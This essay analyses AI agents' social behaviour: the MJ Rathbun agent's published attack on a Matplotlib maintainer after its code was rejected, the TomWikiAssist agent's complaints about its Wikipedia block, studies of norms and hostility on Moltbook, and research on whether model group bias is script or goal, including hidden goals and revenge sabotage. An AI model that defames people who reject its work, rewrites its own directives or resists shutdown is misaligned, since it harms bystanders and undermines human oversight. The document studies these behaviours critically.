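| Grievance | Shambaugh closed my first pull request, though nothing was wrong with the code | She sent my story back without a word about the writing |
| Imputed motive | My work threatened him, and he was protecting his "little fiefdom" | She is afraid of new talent |
| Charge of hypocrisy | His own 25% speed-up went in, but my 36% speed-up did not | She printed a weaker story by a friend last month |
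| Appeal to principle | This is discrimination, and projects should judge code on its merits | Magazines should care about writing, not connections |
| Appeal to the audience | Are we going to let people like him decide who contributes? | Are we going to let people like her decide who gets read? |

The agent also searched the internet for personal information about Shambaugh and used it to argue that he was "better than this". Shambaugh says the article presented invented details as facts.

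The agent had little basis for its claim about Shambaugh's motives. It wrote that seeing an AI improve the code had made him doubt his own value, but he had found the improvement himself and offered it to beginners. According to its log, the agent had analysed the task description, so it had at least some of this context. Its charge of hypocrisy was also weak, because it compared two changes by how much time they saved, and Shambaugh hadn't rejected the agent's code for being too slow.

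In the article, the agent also spoke for a group, presenting itself as one of many AI contributors facing discrimination and complaining that Shambaugh had hidden comments from other bots. Chen and Lee assigned their agents to teams, but no one had assigned this agent to one. However, Shambaugh's note had already distinguished AI agents from human contributors, so the agent may have adopted that distinction from him. It was also defending its own pull request, and the article doesn't show whether it would have done the same for another agent.

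### The apology

The other maintainers replied in the thread. Jody Klymak said that AI agents were now doing "personal takedowns", and Tim Hoffmann urged the agent to behave and understand the project's policy on AI. Shambaugh wrote the agent a long answer. He called the article a wholly inappropriate response to a closed request, but offered the agent grace and asked for the same in return.

By 12 February, when Shambaugh published his first post, the agent had apologised in the thread and on its blog. It kept proposing code changes to other projects. According to the report that SoylentNews reposted, the accusing article was no longer at the address in the agent's comment, but Shambaugh says it stayed online after the apology.

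The agent may have apologised because of the maintainers' replies or because its operator corrected it. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces in his fourth post, the operator says that the agent reported the negative reactions and that they replied to it, "you should act more professional". The operator doesn't say when they sent this message, so it may have come after the apology.

### The character file

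The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". They wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to open scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. OpenClaw keeps a description of the agent's character in a file called SOUL.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session.

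The operator released a copy of this file. It begins by telling the agent that it is important and "a scientific programming God", and then gives a list of "core truths". Several of them could have encouraged the article:

- "Have strong opinions" tells the agent to stop hedging and commit to a view.
- "Don't stand down" tells it not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it, and to push back when necessary.
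- "Call things out" says to be frank when someone is about to do something dumb, with "charm over cruelty".
- "Champion Free Speech" tells it always to support the right to free speech.

The full "Call things out" entry is addressed to the user and concerns the user's own mistakes, although the phrase alone sounds like an instruction to shame people. "Don't stand down" fits the incident better, since the agent treated a closed request as an attempt to push it around.

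Other lines should have discouraged the article. One, described in the file as its only real rule, begins "Don't be an asshole", and another makes brevity mandatory, yet the agent wrote about 1,100 words attacking a volunteer's character. The file may have made a confrontation more likely, but it can't fully explain what the agent did, because the agent ignored these lines.

Shambaugh is struck by how ordinary the released file is. It contains no jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safety training) and no instruction to be malicious. OpenClaw's default file is milder, with advice to be "genuinely helpful", to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking for help. The released file has no line about being helpful.

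The agent could also rewrite the file, which ends, "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it." The agent was supposed to tell the user about any change, but the operator says they don't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" entered the file or changed. The agent had used Moltbook, a social network for agents, early on and could have picked up ideas there. Without earlier versions of the file, nobody can tell which lines the operator wrote and which the agent added.

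### Little supervision

By the operator's account, the agent mostly managed itself. The operator told it to set up scheduled reminders to check for mentions, find projects, open pull requests and respond to comments. They also told it to run a blog, so they could read about its work there instead of in messages. Their messages to it were mostly five to ten words long, such as "respond how you want". When the agent told them about a comment, they usually told it to reply without asking.

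Under these instructions, the agent didn't need a new order or anyone's approval to publish a post about a rejected request. If the operator's account is true, the agent turned that post into a personal attack without being told to.

The operator denies telling the agent to attack Shambaugh's profile and says they didn't read the article before it was published. In one line of the denial, the operator wrote that they "did tell it what to say", but the surrounding lines suggest that they meant to write "did not". The operator didn't explain why they kept the agent running for six days after the attack.

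### Who was responsible for the article

In Shambaugh's personal judgment, there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without the operator directing or approving it, and a 20% chance that the operator did direct or approve it. He leaves a 5% chance that there was no agent and a human wrote the article or prompted a chatbot for it.

The activity record makes it unlikely that MJ Rathbun was a person posing as an agent. Shambaugh used the agent's GitHub data to show that it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the article eight hours into that stretch. A human author was more plausible because no agent was known to have attacked anyone in this way before, and because people do pose as agents. Shambaugh cites an early study from Tsinghua University which estimated that humans posing as bots produced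 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

The writing also suggests that the agent, rather than its operator, wrote the posts. The two posts, each roughly 1,000 words long, appeared in quick succession and contained more research than a human could have done by hand in that time. They had the dashes, bold type and uniform tone typical of model-written text. The operator's statement had spelling mistakes, a different voice and even a different kind of apostrophe.

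Most of the evidence that the operator directed the attack shows only that they could have done so. They could send the agent messages throughout the 59 hours, and the only available logs cover its actions on GitHub. They waited six days to come forward, stayed anonymous and gave what Shambaugh calls a half-hearted apology. They may also have invented the character file. A copy in one of the agent's blog posts matches it except that the last several lines are missing, but this is weak evidence that the file is genuine because the operator could also publish on that blog. Someone launched a cryptocurrency named RATHBUN an hour or two after the story began to spread, which suggests a possible profit motive, but Shambaugh thinks unconnected opportunists were probably behind it.

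The activity record can't show whether the operator directed the attack, because an agent working around the clock could still have received a one-line order to retaliate. On this question, Shambaugh relies partly on the operator's denial and partly on the agent's comment that it received guidance about arguing with maintainers only after the incident. But in the same comment the agent claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh warned in his third post against giving the comment much weight.

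He also argues that a troll would have attacked more people and wouldn't have apologised, and that there was little reason to expect the story to spread so widely. These points are reasonable, but an operator who wanted a reaction could have stopped after getting one. The evidence that a model wrote the article is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the operator had no part in it, and 20% may be too low for the second explanation.

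Shambaugh splits the 75% between two versions but doesn't give separate figures. In one, the operator wrote a combative character file and then neglected the agent. Grammatical errors in the file, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", support this version because they look like human writing. In the other, the agent gradually changed its own character by editing the file. Many of the other lines read like a model's writing, and the default file encourages the agent to edit it. Shambaugh thinks the truth is somewhere in between, and that the operator wrote a few lines and the agent added some.

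The model that wrote the article is also unknown. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such an attack when asked through their websites. One of his readers objected that an operator wouldn't ask for a hit piece in those words and could instead ask for an emotional reply to discrimination. Without the model's name and the full log, researchers can't rerun the episode to see how often it ends the same way.

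### What followed for Shambaugh and Matplotlib

The article didn't get the code accepted. In later discussion, the maintainers decided that the speed-up was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to accept from anyone. A reader of Shambaugh's blog argued that he could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the code on technical grounds. But the maintainers hadn't yet identified those grounds when he rejected it, and the rule about human contributors already applied.

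The article persuaded some readers, evidently including people who had seen only the agent's version. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the full thread. His estimate is informal, and commenters may not be typical of readers.

Ars Technica, a technology news site, then published an article about the incident with quotations that Shambaugh had never written or said. It later withdrew the article and admitted that AI had generated the quotations, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh's blog blocks automated readers, so he suspects that a chatbot couldn't open the page and made up plausible quotations instead.

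Shambaugh also worries that an employer's AI system could find the accusation and take it as fact. Summaries can badly misread the record. For example, Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* describes the agent's apology as a post about one person's frustration with a charting library, with no relevance to AI safety.

When Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research his situation, their safety filters often ended the conversation. He took this as self-regulation by the large AI companies. Two readers offered another explanation, at least for Claude. People had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a string of characters that makes Claude stop responding, so a Claude model that visited those pages would have stopped regardless of what the article said.

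Shambaugh was unusually well placed to cope. He knew the author was an agent and not an obsessive person who might hurt him, he had already removed his personal details from data brokers, and he had hours free that day to write a reply. He has since called for rules to identify agents and make their operators traceable and liable. He also asked the operator to shut the agent down and GitHub to preserve its account as a public record. By the time of his fourth post, the agent was no longer active on GitHub.

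### A similar case on Wikipedia

The most similar later case began in March 2026, when an agent named TomWikiAssist started writing Wikipedia articles without approval to run as a bot. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteer editors flagged its work on 6 March, and it admitted to being an OpenClaw agent built on Claude. One editor silenced it with the character string that makes Claude stop responding, and another blocked its account.

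Several days later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked what its purpose had been, and it replied on the one page it could still edit. After another attempt to silence it failed, it filed a complaint there accusing an editor of calling it a "clanker", an insult for robots, and of harassing it by trying to shut it down. Because of the block, it couldn't take the complaint to Wikipedia's administrators, so it asked uninvolved editors to do so. Wikipedia then stopped it from editing that page too.

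In a 12 March post on its own blog, quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook*, the agent called the original block "Fair" but complained about its treatment. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes it objecting that editors had "interrogated" it about whether it was real enough to have chosen its own topics.

Both agents responded to exclusion by accusing people of unfair treatment and appealing to an audience. TomWikiAssist was more restrained. It accepted that it had broken a rule and based its complaint on Wikipedia's own policies on civility and harassment, whereas MJ Rathbun speculated about its target's insecurities. TomWikiAssist's operator may also have influenced its blog posts. According to *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, he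 said he might have suggested that it write about the episode.

Not every excluded agent protests. On 19 March, Wikipedia editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had edited a range of articles and ignored warnings. It stopped editing without filing a complaint, and editors blocked it.

Two publicised cases can't show how often agents behave this way, because an agent that quietly accepts a rejection is unlikely to make the news. On 14 November, Matias (2026) asked in a social media post that linked to Shambaugh's account whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment. He expected both deliberate and unintended cases to become more common.

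## Agents enforcing rules on Moltbook

Moltbook is a public forum for AI agents, and its archive records far more of how agents treat one another than a few publicised disputes do. Accounts on the site warned others about unsafe advice and complained about spam, much as people do on human forums. But they hardly ever downvoted posts, which was the only sanction available to them. People could also post as agents or tell agents what to post, so nobody knows how many of the warnings were the agents' own. The anti-human posts that made Moltbook famous were a very small share of its posts.

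### How the site worked

Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr launched Moltbook in late January 2026. It resembles Reddit, with agents posting, commenting and voting in topic communities, but people are only supposed to watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer. After an operator installs Moltbook's instructions, a timer makes the agent regularly fetch a checklist from the site and work through it. The agent reads the feed and may comment or post.

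Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, but *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found only 15,083 accounts that had posted or commented by 8 February. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that the security company Wiz discovered Moltbook had left its database open. The data showed about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents, and anyone with an agent's key could post under its name. The site went offline for about 44 hours from 31 January, and operators then had to reconnect their agents.

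Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March for an undisclosed price, and the founders joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs. According to The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions*, a Meta executive said existing users could keep using the site for now and praised Moltbook's registry, which ties verified agents to human owners. The main studies of Moltbook all use data from before the sale.

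### Warnings about instructions

An agent that follows bad advice can delete files or leak passwords, so other agents have a reason to object to such advice. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) looked for these objections in 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments.

They scored each post by counting words and phrases that tell the reader to act, such as "run", "use", "must" and "how to", and dividing by the post's length. They called the 7,173 posts (18.4%) that scored above zero "action-inducing". They then sorted the comments by keyword into endorsement, norm enforcement, toxicity and everything else. Wording such as "unsafe", "risky", "don't do this" or "against rules" marked a comment as norm enforcement.

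Most comments fell into the last category. Endorsements were more common than warnings, and insults were rare. Warnings made up a larger share of comments on action-inducing posts than on other posts, while endorsements made up a slightly smaller share. Manik and Wang call the difference in warnings significant, but they show it only in a chart, without an exact figure, and report no statistical test.

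The score also counts instructions whether or not they are dangerous, so advice to use a password manager counts as much as advice to switch one off. Since a single matching word is enough, long posts are more likely to qualify, whatever their topic. The comment keywords have a similar weakness. For example, "Useful guide, the old method was risky" contains a warning word but praises the post. Many instructions on Moltbook probably concern software security, where words such as "unsafe" are common, so some of the rise may come from the topic. Manik and Wang accept that their rules can miss sarcasm and context.

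Even a genuine warning is a weak example of in-group punishment. It takes nothing from the author, and the agent giving the warning may have wanted to protect readers rather than enforce a rule.

### Post formats and a flood of spam

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether communities on Moltbook have rules and defend them. Its dataset covers about 148,000 agents and a million posts from the site's first month.

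The researchers looked for norms in the 189 communities with at least 100 posts. A program turned each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped similar posts into clusters. GPT-5.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, then read the ten posts nearest the centre of each cluster and judged whether they clearly followed a format specific to that community, such as a required tag or a fixed order of fields. It judged that 406 of the 861 clusters did, and 130 communities had at least one such cluster.

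A "norm" in this study is therefore a recurring post format. Members may have learned the format and come to expect it, but a single automated account reposting a template would produce the same cluster. The ten most typical posts also make a cluster look more uniform than it is. Because the model was given posts from one community at a time, it couldn't check whether the same format was common elsewhere. So the 130 communities didn't necessarily have rules of conduct, let alone a norm of favouring their own members.

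Feng and colleagues checked the model's judgments against posts for mbc-20, a scheme in which agents create ("mint") tokens by posting short lines of code. Every minting post contains a fixed signature that a simple text search can find. Nearly all the posts in the clusters the model described as minting had this signature, and almost none in the other clusters did. This shows that the model can recognise a rigid template, which is the easiest case.

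The researchers also used the minting posts to study enforcement. These posts made up 57.2% of the dataset, and 356,389 of them appeared on 9 February alone. The researchers excluded 29 communities whose descriptions mentioned cryptocurrency or tokens, and called any other community "invaded" if minting posts had appeared in it. They then collected 886 posts that discussed minting in ordinary language and classified 217 as strong complaints, 88 as soft complaints and the rest as neutral mentions.

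| | All communities | Discussed minting | Complained at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invaded | 47 | 30 | 21 |
| Not invaded | 113 | 60 | 30 |

Among communities that discussed minting, 70% of the invaded ones and 50% of the others complained. When communities that didn't discuss minting are included, 45% of the invaded ones and 27% of the others complained.

Feng and colleagues interpret the complaints from communities that had not been invaded as enforcement across community borders, but a simpler explanation is that agents were annoyed by their feeds and complained in whichever community they normally used. Agents read a shared feed, and minting posts made up 96% of all posts on 9 February. One of the soft complaints, "my feed is 90% JSON blobs", sounds like this kind of annoyance (JSON is the format of the minting code).

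The complaints also had no demonstrated link to the post formats in the first half of the study. They were about spam, which would be unwelcome even in a community with no format. They were separate posts, so the minting accounts may never have seen them.

The sorting of complaints is another weak point. Feng and colleagues print the instructions they gave the model for recognising norms, but not those for recognising complaints, and they report no comparison with human readers. A model could mistake a joke for a complaint, or count an advertisement as one because it begins by complaining about spam. One complaint was enough to put a community in the last column, so a few errors could noticeably change the totals.

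### Few sanctions behind the words

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, take a much less favourable view of social life on Moltbook. They collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments up to 9 March and conclude that the site has the outward features of a social network but little of the behaviour those features are meant to support. They report no evidence that agents enforce community norms. The table compares some of their measures with figures they cite for human platforms.

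| Measure | Moltbook | Human platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Authors who comment in their own thread | 8.6% | 30–40% (Reddit) |
| Interactions that the other party returns | 3.3% | 22% (Twitter), 30–60% (Reddit) |
| Downvotes as a share of votes on posts | 0.6% | 10–20% (Reddit) |

In 85.6% of the threads that had comments, no comment received a reply. The 6.7 million comments received only 1,084 downvotes, and 97.3% of the comments had no upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues also used a classifier trained on human debates to check how comments related to the text they answered. It found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of cases and disagreement in only 0.01%.

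The disagreement figure is hard to believe, because in the same paper the researchers label 78,110 posts and comments, 3.1% of those they classified, as toxic. An insult doesn't have to contain an argument, but the gap between the two figures is so large that the debate classifier probably missed a lot of disagreement. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may not suit text written by agents.

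Zerhoudi and colleagues' results are easier to reconcile with MoltNet than the two papers' conclusions suggest. In MoltNet, Feng and colleagues counted complaints, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues mainly looked at votes, replies and lasting exchanges. Agents can complain about spam without doing anything to stop it. The ten accounts that posted the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. In laboratory games, many agents gave up points to punish a cheater, but the experimenter had presented them with that choice.

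The site's checklist may explain much of this. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and compared activity before and after each change. The files had long included advice to upvote good posts and correct wrong ones, but for most of the period voting wasn't a step in the checklist, and agents seldom voted. A redesign around 1 March added an instruction to upvote everything they enjoyed, and the share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8%.

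The site's own limits had larger effects. When it capped what new accounts could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of first-day actions fell by 88%. After it banned cryptocurrency promotion in its main community on 14 February, the number of posts there promoting cryptocurrency fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. But activity also fell across the whole site at the same time, and the share of the community's posts that promoted cryptocurrency fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%.

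Several things were changing on the site at once, so these before-and-after comparisons leave the exact effects uncertain. But they suggest that the lack of downvotes is weak evidence of what agents will tolerate, since an agent following a checklist with no step for punishment will rarely punish anyone. The instructions could also have caused some of the warnings that Manik and Wang counted, because agents were told to correct posts that were wrong.

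### How much of it was human

Some researchers treat every account on Moltbook as an agent. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), for example, describes a society with no human users. The open database makes that assumption unsafe. Price and colleagues avoid claims about who or what wrote the posts because the site verified accounts poorly.

Shambaugh cited an estimate that 54% of activity on Moltbook was human. The figure almost certainly comes from Li, of Tsinghua University, who counted accounts rather than activity. Li looked only at the 9,838 accounts, out of 55,932, that had at least five posts, and found that 54.8% of them posted at irregular times. Li takes this as a sign that a person was prompting the agent, but that person need not have written the posts or pretended to be a bot.

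The method relies on the timer. An agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, while a person steps in whenever they like. For each account, Li calculated

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

and classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3%) and accounts above 1 as human-influenced (54.8%). The other 29.9% fell in between.

An agent can easily score above 1 without human help. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook shortened the timer from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's two weeks of data. An agent that kept perfectly to its schedule, with six gaps of four hours followed by thirty of half an hour, would score 1.2. An agent that wakes on time but posts on only a random tenth of those occasions would score about 0.95 in the long run, and could well score above 1 if it made only a few posts.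 Zerhoudi and colleagues also found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active long-lasting accounts, whose typical gap between actions was under four minutes. They counted comments as well as posts, so the scores aren't directly comparable with Li's, but accounts this busy are clearly automated.

Li checked the method mainly against the site's shutdown. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site came back, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li argues that people had to reconnect their agents by hand, so the accounts with attentive operators returned first. But Li contradicts this when explaining the high share of regular accounts over the first few days after the restart, saying that those agents needed no reconnecting and returned before the human operators did. Li did not know for certain how any account was operated, and neither the content of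 the posts nor the owners' profiles matched the timing classes.

The 54.8% figure is therefore too uncertain to show how much or how little humans were involved. Regular timing doesn't rule out human influence, because an operator can write "call out spam" in an agent's character description and then let the agent post on a timer.

Half of all first comments on Moltbook arrived within 55 seconds of the post, and a tenth within six seconds, so programs must have produced a large share of the comments. The warnings Manik and Wang studied were comments, so they are more likely to be in a model's own words than the complaints in MoltNet, which were separate posts that a person could have taken time to prompt. Even if a model chose the words, a person may still have told the agent to object.

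### Hostility and the screenshots

The posts that spread most widely were about humans. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta Platforms to acquire AI social network Moltbook for Agentic AI chops*, one thread, "The AI Manifesto: Total Purge", included the line "For too long, humans used us as slaves". Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site.

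Li searched the full collection by keyword and found that anti-human content made up 0.43% of posts before the shutdown and 0.06% afterwards. Li attributes the fall to operators who had not yet reconnected their agents, though the novelty may have worn off or other kinds of post may have displaced it. The first account to post such content had a score of 0.881, in Li's undecided range. Some of the material was ordinary spam, including 118 identical posts that offered to trade votes under the slogan "AI Agents United - No more humans", all from highly irregular accounts.

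Other figures look more alarming but measure something broader. Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled 17.3% of posts and comments as manipulative, a category that includes anti-human rhetoric along with flattery, appeals to fear and demands for obedience. They labelled each text by its similarity to examples that people had already labelled. This method put 38% of the texts about agents' identity or consciousness in the category, so the labels may partly reflect the subject. Zerhoudi and colleagues also cite an earlier report by Riegler and Gautam that found widespread anti-human sentiment in 19,802 posts. That finding is hard to reconcile with Li's count unless the two used very different definitions.

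Agents were fairly mild towards one another. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports that 8% of 3,050 posts and 5% of 5,839 comments were negative in tone. Feng and colleagues used a stricter measure that counted only insults and other attacks on others. By that measure, posts on Moltbook and Reddit were about equally hostile, but comments were much less hostile on Moltbook than on Reddit. Hostile comments usually got no reply, and the replies they did get were mostly neutral.

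When a post attacked someone, 13.7% of the comments under it were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. This doesn't prove that agents copy each other's hostility, because an inflammatory topic could produce both the hostile post and the hostile comments. If people were prompting agents to get attention, they probably increased the hostility overall, and agents left to themselves may have been even milder.

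None of these studies measured hostility towards a rival group of agents. Measuring it would require comparing how an agent treats members of its own community with how it treats members of others, but 85.6% of the agents in MoltNet were active in only one community.

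## Learned script or the system's own goal

Most of the group behaviour that researchers have found in language models fits a learned social script better than a goal of the system's own. The clearest exception comes from July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI talked like a loyal group while they worked together for passing scores on a test. The argument for a script has four premises:

1. Human writing contains a great deal of group loyalty, punishment and public shaming, and models learn to continue human writing.
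2. Models behave in these ways even when they have nothing to gain.
3. The behaviour follows the label or example in the model's context, and it reverses when the example does.
4. An agent with a goal would behave differently. It would pursue the same outcome when the wording changed, try another method when the first failed, and give something up to succeed.

The evidence about human writing is good, because Hu and colleagues could strengthen or weaken a model's bias by changing the text it learned from. But a model could learn a behaviour from text and then use it for a purpose. Children learn to apologise by imitation, and some later apologise to get out of trouble. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the other three premises.

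### Nothing to gain

Soffer and colleagues argue that models show group bias without a motive. People evolved in small groups whose members depended on one another, so they benefited from trusting insiders and doubting strangers, and copying the majority was an easy way to pick up local knowledge. A model has no group to belong to, no reputation to protect and nothing to lose by disagreeing with others. Yet the models in their experiment adopted wrong answers from Blue participants more readily than from Green ones. They think the bias most likely comes from training text, through which a model inherits the behaviour that an evolved motive produced in people, but not the motive itself.

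They suggest that this could explain why the effects were smaller than in people and why most disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, because a statistical habit should be easier to override than an evolved drive.

Neither result is strong support. An in-group majority swayed the models much less than it swayed people. But a Green majority cut the rate at which models adopted a wrong answer by about two thirds, and an out-group majority cut the human rate by three quarters, so the two effects are proportionally similar. People can also overcome a prejudice by reasoning, and this doesn't show that the prejudice never served them. Soffer and colleagues warn that written reasoning often leaves out the cues that influenced an answer, so a model may still be using a label it doesn't mention.

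Their comparison with flattery is more useful. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can reward a model for pleasing its user. Models seeking people's approval should have followed human majorities most closely, but these models followed AI majorities more. A wish to please also doesn't explain why they agreed less with Green participants than with unlabelled ones. These results make approval-seeking an unlikely motive, but they don't rule out others.

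It is hard to be sure that a model trained by reward has nothing to gain. It gains nothing in the conversation itself, but it may behave as it does because similar behaviour earned rewards in training. Soffer and colleagues note that developers publish a lot about how models should treat users and much less about how they should treat other AI agents. Their guidance on agents mostly concerns whose instructions to follow. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether models trust other AI systems because of their training or despite it. Training agents together, with rewards for collaboration, could strengthen that trust. The assumption that a model has nothing to gain is safer for Blue and Green, since a developer would have little reason to reward loyalty to a colour.

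A mathematical model shows how little a group bias requires. In Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, one simulated agent hears another's opinion on a yes-or-no question. The listener calculates a number h, which is positive if it agrees and further from zero the more confident it is. A biased listener replaces h with

h + bκᵣκₑ

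where b is the strength of the bias, and κᵣ and κₑ mark the groups of the listener and the speaker with 1 or −1. The product of the two is 1 if they share a group and −1 if they don't. With a positive b, the listener overestimates its agreement with its own group and underestimates its agreement with the other. Agreement builds trust in this model, so the listener comes to trust its own group more.

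The shift is the same for every question, and the formula doesn't include how well either group does. An agent can therefore favour its group without having any goal for it. This doesn't show that language models work the same way. Caticha and colleagues compared their general rules for changing opinions and trust with a language model's behaviour, and the direction of change matched in 94.7% and 86.0% of measurements, but they assumed the group term themselves.

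Soffer and colleagues are similarly cautious about real models. Their results don't show whether a model told that it belongs to Group Blue classifies itself as a member, in something like the human sense, or only associates the label with an expected answer.

### Characters can have goals

Another explanation for the behaviour is that models play roles. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a detailed version of this view in *The Persona Selection Model*, published on a research blog run by Anthropic. They don't claim the idea as their own and list Shanahan and colleagues (2023) among those who discussed it earlier.

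Marks and colleagues argue that to predict human writing well, a model has to learn to simulate the people and fictional characters in it. Further training then selects and refines one character, the helpful "Assistant" that users talk to. They think it can be misleading to attribute beliefs and goals to the model itself, but reasonable to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with a character in a novel.

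In one example, Claude Opus 4 had to continue a private train of thought that began with a warning not to reveal its secret goal. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged this goal. The model apparently supplied a goal that suited the character. So when an agent states a goal, as MJ Rathbun did in calling for "AI contributor rights", the statement may itself be part of a script.

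The account also explains why a small change in context can give a model a very different character. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code could lead it to express a desire to harm people. When other researchers used the same code but changed the requests to ask explicitly for insecure code, the model's broader behavior did not change in this way. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who inserts security flaws unasked is probably malicious or incompetent, while someone who does it on request is following instructions. The model becomes more like the kind of person the training examples suggest.

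A character description could have a similar effect on an agent. MJ Rathbun's file described it as a programming God and included an instruction not to stand down, and a person like that might well respond to a rejection with a public accusation. Marks and colleagues warn of a related danger in which a model portrays the Assistant as resenting how people treat it, and the Assistant then sabotages its developer in revenge.

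This blurs the contrast between a script and a goal. Marks and colleagues loosely define agency as having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions and acting to bring about the preferred states. A simulated character can do all of this. To play an ambitious colleague convincingly, a model has to work out what that colleague would do after a setback, and it may then change its methods as an agent with its own goal would. A researcher should be able to tell the two apart by replacing the character description, keeping the task the same and checking whether the agent still pursues the same outcome.

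Marks and colleagues describe several views of where the goals might come from. On one view, the model runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program, and has no aims of its own. On the opposite view, the model has its own aims, possibly quite alien ones, and plays the Assistant to serve them. An intermediate possibility is that a model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to switch to whichever character held their attention. The whole system would then pursue engagement even if none of the characters had that aim. Similarly, if public accusations often got an agent's work accepted during training, the training would favour characters who make them.

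The evidence on these views is limited. When Marks and colleagues gave trained models text outside the usual chat format, the models mostly continued it as a base model would, which counts against a strong hidden agent. But they found an exception when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless task and a harmful request. The model made the coin land on the harmless task 88% of the time and on the harmful one 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. Because Sonnet 4.5 was writing the user's words, the preference had spread beyond the Assistant character's own lines.

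Marks and colleagues are unsure how fully their account explains the behaviour of AI assistants. They point out that programs trained only by reward, with no human games to imitate, have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. With much more reward training, language models could therefore develop goals that don't belong to any character. They also caution that current tools may detect human-like patterns inside a model more easily than unfamiliar ones, which would make the evidence for their account look stronger than it is.

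An agent with tools can do harm even if it is only playing a role. The article about Scott Shambaugh was public whether it came from a character, a script or a goal. The explanation matters mainly for prevention, because removing the cue or the audience should stop scripted behavior, while an agent with a goal would look for another way to reach it.

### Following the cue

The strongest evidence for the third premise is Chen's experiment with prepared histories, in which agents favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so. Agents pursuing their own group's advantage shouldn't have reversed their choices after seeing this example. Chen concludes that the agents conform and have no fixed tendency to favour their group.

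That conclusion is reasonable for a single-author preprint with a large set of experiments, but conformity is itself a disposition. An agent that reliably copies its group has a stable tendency, even if the behaviour it copies varies. Fitting in could even be a goal. A researcher could test this by hiding the log and letting the agent give up points to see it. An agent with the goal of fitting in would have a reason to give up points, while one that only continues the pattern it is shown would not.

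Claude Opus 5.5 is harder to explain as a pattern follower, since it copied its group's generosity towards outsiders but mostly resisted favouring its own side. Something stable limited its conformity, perhaps a rule about its own conduct such as "don't favour your own side". The model could follow such a rule without pursuing any outcome. If fairness between the groups were a goal, the model might also give up points to correct another agent's unfair division, but Chen didn't offer it that choice.

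GPT-6 Astra's response to persecution looks more like a script. When the other group excluded, blamed and robbed Astra's group, the agents' reported attachment to their own group rose by 4.5 points on a scale from −6 to 6, and it rose further when the persecution was worse. People often rally together under attack, and the agents' answers followed that familiar pattern. The persecution also changed how the agents treated peers they knew, but they treated unfamiliar members of their own group exactly as before and showed them no favouritism.

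### Wording, obstacles and cost

The fourth premise suggests several tests, and the results are mixed. Chen's stronger models kept their history effect however the prompt was worded, so the effect didn't depend on one particular phrase. Other changes had a large effect on weaker models. In an experiment with unequal groups, gpt-4.1-mini favoured its own group by 6.7 points when the prompt hid everyone's wealth and by 4.0 when the prompt showed it. Chen reports that showing wealth makes agents less partisan even when everyone has the same amount.

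Some agents also responded differently depending on who suggested switching groups. On nearly all the OpenAI models, few or none took up Chen's free offer to switch. But when the richest other group invited them to join, 93% accepted on gpt-4o and 100% on gpt-4o-mini. An agent that wanted to be richer or to stay loyal should have cared less about who made the suggestion, although a person might also prefer a group that wanted them. On six other OpenAI models and all three Claude models, no more than 3% accepted the invitation. Those agents preferred staying more consistently, but a strong habit can be just as consistent, so this doesn't establish a goal.

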